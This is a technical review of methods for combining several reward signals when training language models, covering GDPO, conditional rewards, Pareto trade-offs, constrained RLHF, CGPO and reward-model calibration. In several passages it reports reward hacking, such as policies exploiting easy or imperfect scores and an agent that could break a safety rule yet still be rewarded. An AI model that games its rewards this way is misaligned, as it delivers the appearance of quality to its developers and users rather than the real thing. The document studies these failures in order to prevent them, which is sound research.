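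The benefit was clearer in training. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts that each had 31 or 32 criteria, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, where a critic model scores answers from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training raised this to 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. These are averages over three runs, which differed little.

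Using the right weights isn't enough to give each criterion the right influence. PointRubric gives hard criteria three times the weight of soft ones, and Fan and colleagues used these weights to define the correct ranking. Applying the same weights to the judge's scores improved Exact in only four of ten settings and lowered it in four others. A criterion's effective weight is $w_k \Delta_k$, so the official weights have the intended effect only if the gains $\Delta_k$ are equal.

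### Normalising each reward separately

Fan and colleagues warn against equalising, but Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia found in *GDPO* that it improved training. They started from a different problem, which is that GRPO can give the same advantages to quite different sets of rewards.

Suppose the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and each answer can earn two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the sample standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2) but the advantages are the same, so the policy learns no more from the second answer than when it earned only one.

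GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimization) normalises each reward before adding them:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is answer $j$'s reward on criterion $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that prompt. The first pair still gets −0.71 and 0.71, because the reward that neither answer earned contributes nothing. The second pair gets −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

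Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. The first was tool calling, with a reward from −3 to 3 for calling the right tool with the right inputs and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was 1.7 points better on accuracy and 0.6 points better on formatting.

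Without dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO does give (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. Training this way resulted in 29.3% accuracy, but none of the answers had the correct format.

The mathematics task rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a difficult competition, GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures:

| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) | Too long, GRPO (%) | Too long, GDPO (%) |
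|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Neither GDPO nor GRPO matched the accuracy of the original models, which exceeded the length limit on 71% to 92% of their answers. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons and GRPO in four. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

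On coding tasks, models trained with GDPO had a test pass rate 1 to 3 percentage points higher than models trained with GRPO when the rewards were for passing tests and keeping answers short. Adding a third reward for code that runs without errors removed nearly all of that advantage, but the GDPO models still produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers.

### Does equalising help or hurt?

The two papers equalise different things. GDPO divides by a reward's standard deviation, which includes both real differences between answers and noise. Fan and colleagues divided by the gain, which reflects only the real differences. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and another has a gain of 2, half the answers satisfy each, and both have noise with a standard deviation of 4:

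| Standard deviation of scores | Clear criterion | Noisy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10.8 | 4.1 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by the gain | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Raw scores give the clear criterion more influence than the noisy one. Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation gives the two equal influence, while dividing by the gain makes the noisy criterion about four times as influential as the clear one. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GDPO does, is therefore safer when gains are small.

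Dividing by the standard deviation can still amplify noise. If all the answers satisfy a criterion equally well, any spread in its scores is noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference on another criterion. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that halving the standard deviation of the reward quadruples the minimum error in the estimated update, other things being equal. Developers add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the spread is tiny.

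Liu and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because programs computed their rewards, for example by counting tokens or running tests. A judge's scores are noisier, but the noise doesn't always outweigh GDPO's benefit. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO beat GRPO when training models to caption images, with language models judging accuracy, coverage and writing.

The papers also measure success differently. A single misordered pair fails Exact, whereas training averages over thousands of groups, so random errors can partly cancel. Fan and colleagues didn't train a policy on scores with equal gains or test division by the standard deviation. Their result is a good reason not to divide by gains, but only a weak reason to avoid GDPO.

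### Later tests of GDPO

Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) found GDPO about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average when answering questions about images. In a coding experiment with seven rewards, reported in *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the two methods' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other at three of four model sizes. At the largest size, 7 billion parameters, GDPO scored 1.6 points higher.

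GDPO's worst result is in *DVAO*, an Alibaba paper by Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with rewards for correctness and length. Average accuracy was 25.8% before training, 39.0% after training on the summed rewards and 13.4% after GDPO. A version that normalised each reward separately but omitted GDPO's final step, normalising across the batch, reached 38.8%, so separate normalisation can't be the whole cause. Yet Liu and colleagues had found that the final step made training more stable. On tool calling, GDPO was more accurate than the summed reward with both models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

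Their own method, DVAO, multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation again:

$$A_j = \frac{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k A_{k,j}}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \,(r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_k))}{\sum_k w_k \sigma_k}$$

The standard deviations cancel in the numerator, so DVAO ranks the answers to a prompt exactly as the plain weighted sum does. It differs from GRPO only in the denominator, which is larger when rewards conflict, so the policy learns less from those prompts. DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy in the same experiment. Hu and colleagues also kept the summed reward and changed only the denominator, and their method had the highest average coding score at all four model sizes. Some of the benefit credited to balancing the rewards may therefore come from changing how much each prompt counts.

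Normalising rewards separately also doesn't stop the others from outweighing one that should always take priority. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, points out that an agent can violate a safety rule and still get a positive advantage under GDPO if it does well enough on everything else.

### When one objective is easier

A criterion can also gain influence by being easy to satisfy. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, both GRPO and GDPO nearly maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the length limit on AIME, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

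With GRPO, this is partly because the weight sometimes cancels out. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, only the length reward differs between them. Multiplying it by 0.25 makes both the differences and their standard deviation four times smaller, and GRPO divides one by the other, so the advantages don't change. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that a tiny secondary reward can take over training this way in agents that rarely complete their tasks. Removing the division by the standard deviation kept training from collapsing in those experiments, but it ruined formatting in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, so it isn't a general solution.

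GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so they don't cancel in this way. But it can penalise rare failures heavily. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough, and the one long answer is correct. A plain sum would score that answer the same as a short wrong one. Under GDPO, the long correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length, a total of −2.87, while a short wrong answer gets −1 and +0.26, a total of −0.74. The policy therefore learns to avoid the correct answer more strongly than the wrong one.

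Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of a reward as its average approaches the maximum:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reduction. If the averages in the example hold for the whole batch and $\gamma$ is 1, the weights become 0.5 for correctness and 0.0625 for length. The long correct answer now gets 0.26 and a short wrong one −0.48. This method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics tests, though each configuration had only one training run. Yuan, Fan and colleagues also shift weight towards lagging rewards in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and report that this works with both GRPO and GDPO.

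#### Paying the easy reward only after the hard one

A stricter solution is to withhold the easy reward until the answer has earned the hard one:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a threshold. In the mathematics task, an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Every wrong answer then gets a total of 0, a long correct answer gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. Changing the weight on length changes the gap between the two correct answers but can't put a wrong answer first.

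Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-7B. On AIME, it raised accuracy but also allowed more long answers:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Too long (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

GDPO with the conditional reward was the only combination to beat the original model. On the other four benchmarks, making the reward conditional changed GDPO's accuracy by less than 2 points. The weights also became more useful, because reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, as a developer would expect.

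*What Broke & Why* supports the same approach. It describes four training runs with versions of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler reward that made secondary terms depend on correctness. One attempt ran out of memory and another crashed or was unstable, so this isn't a clean comparison.

The drawback of a conditional reward is that it treats all wrong answers alike, even if some are much shorter or better formatted. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, keep these distinctions by combining advantages instead of rewards. When the main and secondary advantages have the same sign, their method adds them. When they conflict, it shrinks the main advantage without letting it change sign:

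$$A = A_{\text{main}} \left[ 1 - \tanh\!\left( \frac{\alpha |A_{\text{second}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|} \right) \right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the secondary reward. With $\alpha$ = 1, a wrong answer with a main advantage of −0.5 and a length advantage of +1 would get +0.5 from a plain sum, which encourages it. The formula gives −0.02. If its length advantage were −1, it would get −1.5, so the policy still learns that a short wrong answer is better than a long one.

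With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 59.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for GRPO and 50.9% for GDPO. It also kept more answers within the length limit than either. Two of the benchmarks were AIME exams with 30 questions each, so one question changes those scores by 3.3 points.

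## What is given up when a model is optimised for several scores at once?

A rule for combining scores sets how much of one quality a policy should give up for another. How much it has to give up depends on which outcomes it can reach. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a policy and measures how complete and how brief each one's answers are on average:

```
Brevity
5 |   A
4 |           B
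3 |
2 |       D           C
1 |
0 +---+---+---+---+---+
  0   1   2   3   4   5   Completeness
```

B scores higher than D on both completeness and brevity, so a policy at D can move to B without giving anything up. None of A, B and C beats another on both criteria. They form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no criterion can improve without another getting worse. Moving from B to C, for example, gains two points of completeness but loses two of brevity.

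### What a weighted sum can miss

If three outcomes have scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), all three are on the Pareto front, but maximising a weighted sum never selects the third. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4, and the larger of the first two is always at least 0.5. Weighted sums can reach the whole front only if no point on it lies below a line between two others, as (0.4, 0.4) does here.

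But a language model samples its answers, so it can give the first kind of answer half the time and the second kind the other half. Its average scores are then (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both criteria. Mixing doesn't need a larger KL budget, because a mixture's divergence from the starting model is at most the average of the two policies' divergences. If only averages matter, mixtures fill in every dent and missing the third outcome is no loss.

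But a user usually receives one answer rather than the average of several. Suppose the scores are for accuracy and clarity, and a patient can act on medical advice only if it scores at least 0.3 on each. The mixture gives half the patients an accurate answer they can't follow and the other half a clear answer that is wrong, so it helps none of them. The third outcome helps every patient, even though its scores are lower than the mixture's averages.

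The result therefore depends on whether a rule combines the scores of each answer or the policy's average scores. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tchebycheff rule, which considers only the largest shortfall from a target, to reach parts of the front that weighted sums miss. The paper applies the rule to average scores. With a target of (1, 1), the mixture's largest shortfall is 0.5 and the third outcome's is 0.6, so the mixture still wins. If the rule is applied to each answer separately, the largest shortfalls for the three outcomes are 1, 1 and 0.6, so the third outcome wins.

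### Real conflicts and conflicts made by training

Some trade-offs are inherent in the task. For example, a fuller answer is usually longer, and no training method can change that. Other trade-offs arise because the policy can't move far enough from its starting point, or because the scores are wrong.

A limit on KL divergence from the starting model can create a trade-off between two qualities even when they are compatible. Suppose a tenth of the starting model's answers are accurate, a tenth are clear, and the two qualities are unrelated, so one answer in a hundred is both. A model that gives only the accurate answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, and so does a model that gives only the clear ones. A model that gives only answers that are both has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With a limit of 3, a developer would see a trade-off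 between accuracy and clarity, even though the starting model can already write answers that have both.

Scores can also conflict because one of them is faulty. For example, a correctness score that rewards length will conflict with a brevity score even when short answers are just as correct.

To separate these causes, a developer could train policies with several sets of weights and have people rate the answers on each criterion. If the reward model's scores show a trade-off but the human ratings do not, the trade-off comes from errors in the scores. If the human ratings show one too, the developer could train again with a larger KL budget. If the human ratings then improve on both criteria, the original budget was at least partly the cause.

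If a larger KL budget brought no improvement, the result would be harder to interpret, because reward hacking could cancel the budget's benefit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that hard optimisation against an imperfect score inevitably harms true quality at high KL budgets. A more direct test is to ask experts to write answers to the same prompts. If they can beat the policies on both criteria, the conflict isn't inherent in the task. If they can't, it may be inherent, although better answers might still exist.

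### Setting a floor instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to decide how safe a model must be than how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Constrained training maximises one score while keeping the average of another above a floor $f$:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[s] \geq f$$

The usual method turns this into a single objective called the Lagrangian:

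$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[s] - f)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the weight on $s$, and training adjusts it as the policy changes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(f - \mathbb{E}[s])\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the average of $s$ is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and the policy has more reason to improve it. Once the average is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can concentrate on $r$.

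Suppose the second score must average at least 0.4 across the three earlier outcomes. With $\lambda$ at 0, the best outcome is (1, 0), which misses the floor, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, the best outcome becomes (0, 1), which overshoots the floor, so $\lambda$ falls again. The best mixture gives (1, 0) 60% of the time and averages (0.6, 0.4). It meets the floor exactly, but 60% of its answers score 0 on the criterion the floor was meant to protect. The outcome (0.4, 0.4) is not the best at any value of $\lambda$, because for a fixed $\lambda$ the Lagrangian is still a weighted sum.

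#### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or harmful after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. They trained a second model to predict an answer's "cost", using both the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels so that a cost above zero means the answer is harmful.

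They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. One harmful answer can therefore be offset by several very safe ones. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives an update that keeps the multiplier positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

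Here $J_C$ is how far the average cost exceeds its limit, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The researchers estimate $J_C$ with a moving average. They also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates too big.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Alpaca-7B was evidently well inside the Pareto front, so training could improve both qualities. Each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the gains can't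 all be attributed to the constraint.

One test compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on its harmfulness score during training, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low weights made answers more helpful but less safe, and very high weights did the reverse. The middle weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than Safe RLHF, though a fixed weight between those tested might have done better. Adjusting the weight could also have helped by penalising harm heavily while the model was unsafe and more lightly later.

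Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). PPO on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF, which used the separate labels.

Later methods address weaknesses of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its cost limit, and offers a method that guarantees this with high confidence. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another successor constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates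 an answer.

Other methods keep the multiplier fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes its multipliers before training with GRPO, so they don't rise if the policy misses a limit. The paper acknowledges that this is reward shaping, not a solution to a constrained problem.

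#### The point where a score stops being useful

Setting a floor assumes that a higher score is better, at least up to the floor. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a policy raises a score too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches a human reply. The intent score measures whether the reply does the same kind of thing, such as asking a question. To evaluate the policies, they averaged several other automatic measures of the quality and variety of the wording.

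They first trained policies on one score at a time, without a KL penalty. For both scores, the evaluation result improved as the score rose, then got worse as it rose further. They call the turning point the proxy point, because beyond it the score is no longer a proxy for quality.

Moskovitz and colleagues then fitted a surface to the same runs to predict the evaluation from both scores together. It peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points found separately. They had expected this, because the scores are correlated and raising one changes the other. A developer therefore can't find a stopping point for each score separately and assume that both still apply when the scores are combined. The exact location of the joint peak is uncertain, because it is estimated from the fitted surface and the runs may not have reached it.

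Moskovitz and colleagues used the joint peak to set constraints. One version minimises the policy's KL divergence from the starting model while requiring each score to reach its proxy point. This minimum doesn't stop a score from rising too high, so another version requires each score to equal its proxy point. Its multipliers can become negative, which penalises the policy for overshooting. They report that their constrained methods improved evaluation results.

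The experiment used a small model and no human raters. Finding proxy points also requires the evaluation that the reward is meant to replace, which would often mean collecting human ratings during training. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this burden with a method that searches for the points during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted their approach to a learned reward model and used another model for the evaluation. It located the proxy point several times and used the most conservative estimate.

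### Separate rewards for separate tasks

Weights that suit one kind of prompt may not suit another. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) argue that using the same weights for every prompt itself creates a conflict. A large enough model could in principle do as well as possible on both safe and dangerous requests, but training on a weighted sum sacrifices some progress on each task for the other.

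Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method developed at Meta, sorts the training prompts by task. Each task has its own reward model, constraints and training settings, including a limit on KL divergence. CGPO checks whether answers meet the constraints with a "Mixture of Judges", in which each judge is a program or a language model. Answers to mathematics prompts must be correct, and the model must not refuse harmless chat prompts.

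For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, and the judges separate those that pass every check from those that fail at least one. The method has three versions, none of which has a multiplier to tune. Two of them make passing answers with high rewards more likely and failing answers with low rewards less likely. The third trains only on passing answers.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety. Compared with PPO, they report these improvements:

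| Benchmark | What it tests | Improvement over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat and reasoning | 12.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General chat | 7.4% |
| HumanEval | Coding | 5% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 2% |
| MATH and GSM8K | Mathematics | 2% each |
| ARC Challenge | Science knowledge | 2% |

One version of Xu and colleagues' method did best on mathematics and coding, and another did best on the two chat benchmarks. PPO's coding scores dropped sharply after a certain number of training steps, while their method's coding scores kept improving. They attribute the drop to reward hacking.

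The judges probably account for much of this. They can check facts that a preference-based reward model often gets wrong, such as whether a solution is correct, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the benefit of separating tasks. Separating tasks also can't help when two criteria conflict within one answer. For example, the answer to a medical question may need both caution and a direct recommendation.

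Later papers that use CGPO for mathematical reasoning include *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) and *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025). *Think Smarter not Harder* uses CGPO because constraints are easy to add, and describes it as a generalised form of best-of-n.

### Choosing the balance after training

All these methods fix the balance between criteria during training. A developer who wants a different balance has to train again, and users who prefer different balances still get the same model. Several newer methods leave the choice until after training.

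#### Averaging models

*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one model for each criterion, all from the same starting model, then averages their parameters, the numbers inside the network:

$$\theta = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \theta_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ holds the parameters of the model trained on criterion $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Two criteria need two training runs, after which changing the balance only requires a new average. Averaging two models' parameters isn't the same as averaging their answers, and the resulting model isn't guaranteed to be good at both tasks, even if each original is good at its own. Li and colleagues argue that simple averages can fall short at intermediate balances because changes that help one objective may harm another.

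#### One model that takes the weights as input

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a single policy that reads the weights at the start of each prompt. During training, they vary the weights across eleven settings, from all on one criterion to all on the other. For a set of weights $p$, the policy maximises

$$c_1 \sum_{k} p_k J_k \;-\; c_2 \max\big(0,\; \text{MSE}(\bar R, p) - \phi\big)$$

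The first part is a weighted sum of the PPO objectives $J_k$. The second penalises the policy if the mean squared error between its average rewards $\bar R$ and the weights exceeds the tolerance $\phi$. The method recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training to look for an update that improves both parts.

The penalty treats the weights as target scores, so the scale of the rewards matters. With weights of (0.5, 0.5), it could penalise a policy with average rewards of (2, 2) for exceeding the targets.

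He and colleagues compared methods by hypervolume, which for two criteria is the area covered by rectangles drawn from a fixed corner to each outcome. With the corner at zero, A, B and C in the plot at the start of this section cover an area of 17. D adds no area because its rectangle lies inside B's. A larger hypervolume means the outcomes are better or more varied.

| Method | Models trained | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
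|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt (He and colleagues) | 1 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Separate training for each set of weights | 5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

The single model did much better on humour and helpfulness, but only 13% to 15% better on harmlessness and helpfulness. The rank correlation between the weights and the resulting balance of rewards was 1.00 for the first two methods and averaged 0.98 for rewarded soups, so all three followed the order of the weights closely. He and colleagues tried weights that the model hadn't seen in training and found no obvious loss of quality. Reward models supplied all the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice or like the differences.

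The single model from He and colleagues beat five models that were each trained for a particular balance. This is surprising because Li and colleagues treat separate training as the upper limit and argue that a single model can't be best at every balance. The comparison favoured the single model, since He and colleagues measured eleven outcomes for it and only five for separate training, and extra outcomes can raise hypervolume but never lower it. That alone seems unlikely to explain a doubling of hypervolume. The separately trained models may not have reached their best possible performance, in which case the result reflects how easy each method is to train more than the limits of either.

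As a compromise, Li and colleagues compress models trained on single objectives into small add-ons, use merging to build further add-ons for particular balances of objectives, and train small routers to choose among them. In two-objective tests, their method had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups at every balance, again according to reward models.

#### A separate output layer for each objective

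In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the policy a shared network with a separate output layer for each objective. These layers predict the next word, unlike the heads of a reward model, which score a finished answer. Each layer learns through DPO from preference pairs for its own objective, while the shared network learns from all the pairs. When the model writes an answer, it combines the layers' predictions using weights that the user or developer can change.

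Shen and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and on general questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also ran a harder test using only pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree:

| Method | Maths: accuracy (%) | Maths: engagement (%) | General: helpfulness | General: honesty | Labels disagree: helpfulness | Labels disagree: honesty |
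|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 71.1 | 50.1 | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One output layer, pooled data | 72.5 | 71.6 | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Average of separately trained models | 72.6 | 73.5 | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Separate output layers, equal weights | 72.5 | 87.3 | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

When the more helpful answer in each pair was labelled the less honest one, training one output layer on the pooled data made the model much worse on both criteria, while training separate layers improved both. The policy didn't have to choose between the two answers in a pair, and much of the damage came from giving contradictory labels to one output layer. Averaging separately trained models avoided that damage almost as well as using separate layers.

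In mathematics, using two separate output layers instead of one made answers far more engaging, as judged by a language model, with no loss of accuracy. On tutoring dialogues, two layers gave slightly lower accuracy than one (68.9% against 70.4%) and about the same engagement. Reward models scored helpfulness and honesty. The second layer increased response time by about 13% and memory use by 7%.

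Another experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how training can move the front. They had the original Qwen model write several candidates for each step of a solution, and used a scoring model to keep the one most likely to lead to a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.9%, but engagement fell from 51.3% to 45.5%. When they did the same with the model that had separate output layers, accuracy reached 80.0% and engagement was 85.5%. Engagement was still slightly lower than without the step-by-step selection, but it fell much less than it had with the original model.

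### What comparisons reveal about trade-offs

Developers need the Pareto front for people's actual preferences, which they have to infer from data. An ordinary comparison makes people choose one answer even when one is safer and the other is more useful. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a learner could recover if people could also call two options equal or incomparable. Their model learns several rewards from these comparisons without separate labels for each criterion.

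Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between two options on criterion $k$, and $\bar\delta$ the average difference. The model gives each possible response a score:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| First option is better | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| Second option is better | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{\sum_k(\delta_k - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$ |

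The probability of each response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how readily a person calls options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ is their sensitivity to conflict. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0, a person prefers the first option 73% of the time when it is 2 points better on both of two criteria. When it is 2 points better on one and 2 points worse on the other, the most likely response is "incomparable", at 53%.

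Only the sum of the differences and their spread affect these probabilities. With two criteria, this is enough to recover the separate rewards, but not which reward belongs to which criterion or how strongly they conflict. It is not enough with three criteria, because differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2), for example, have the same sum and spread. A person would respond to both the same way, so no amount of data could show whether the first option was better on one criterion or on two.

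Drago and colleagues prove guarantees for a policy trained on a weighted sum of the learned rewards. They assume that the model of human responses is correct, that the learner has matched those responses exactly, and that each reward is a linear function of known features. A policy that is best for equal weights on the learned rewards is then also best for equal weights on the true ones. With two criteria, policies that are best for other weights on the learned rewards are Pareto optimal too. With three, this holds only for weights close to equal. Beyond that range, the policy is only approximately optimal, and the possible error grows as the weights become more uneven. With more than three criteria, the guarantees have no practical use.

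Even with two criteria, the method may not find the whole front. The learner can't determine $\gamma$ from the comparisons, so it has to choose a value. If that value is too high, the learned rewards conflict less than the true ones, and the method misses policies that strongly favour one criterion. Weighted sums also miss any parts of the front that curve inward. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory only in a small grid world, so it is unclear how well it describes people comparing chatbot answers. Asking raters about each criterion separately, as HelpSteer2 did, avoids the ambiguity because each rating is labelled with its criterion.

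## What does a reward score mean, and when is it calibrated?

A reward score must mean the same thing on every prompt to be useful in a rule such as "safety must average at least 0.4", a filter that blocks any answer scoring below 2, or a chart of average reward from month to month. Bradley–Terry training doesn't produce scores that meet this requirement.

### What the Bradley–Terry loss leaves open

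The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. Suppose a model gives the better answer 3.2 on a prompt about rice and 3.2 on a prompt about tax. A second model that subtracts 5 from all the rice scores fits the training comparisons equally well, but gives the same rice answer −1.8. The two scores of 3.2 therefore don't show that the answers are equally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the general result and warns against treating a raw score as an absolute utility.

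One remedy is to penalise the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, calls this a crucial step that developers often overlook. The penalty removes the arbitrary constant, but it doesn't make scores from different pairs comparable as measures of quality, because two excellent answers and two terrible ones would both be centred on zero.

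The constant doesn't matter when all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-n and GRPO. *CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate teaching materials, describes training one policy on slides and interactive web pages with a different reward for each. The two rewards were on different scales, but GRPO never compared a slide with a web page. Comparing two policies' average rewards on the same prompts is also safe, because the constants cancel.

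Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A by 2 points and 30% prefer answer B by 6 points. If each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 62% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although B's average utility is 0.4 points higher. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that when choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their average chance of winning rather than by expected utility.

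### Ratings on an anchored scale

Training on ratings fixes the constant. If raters gave an answer 3 and a head predicts 3, adding 5 to the prediction raises the squared error from 0 to 25. The written descriptions of the ratings, called anchors, also give each number a meaning that doesn't depend on the prompt. In HelpSteer2, a 3 for correctness means "mostly accurate" whether the question is about rice or tax.

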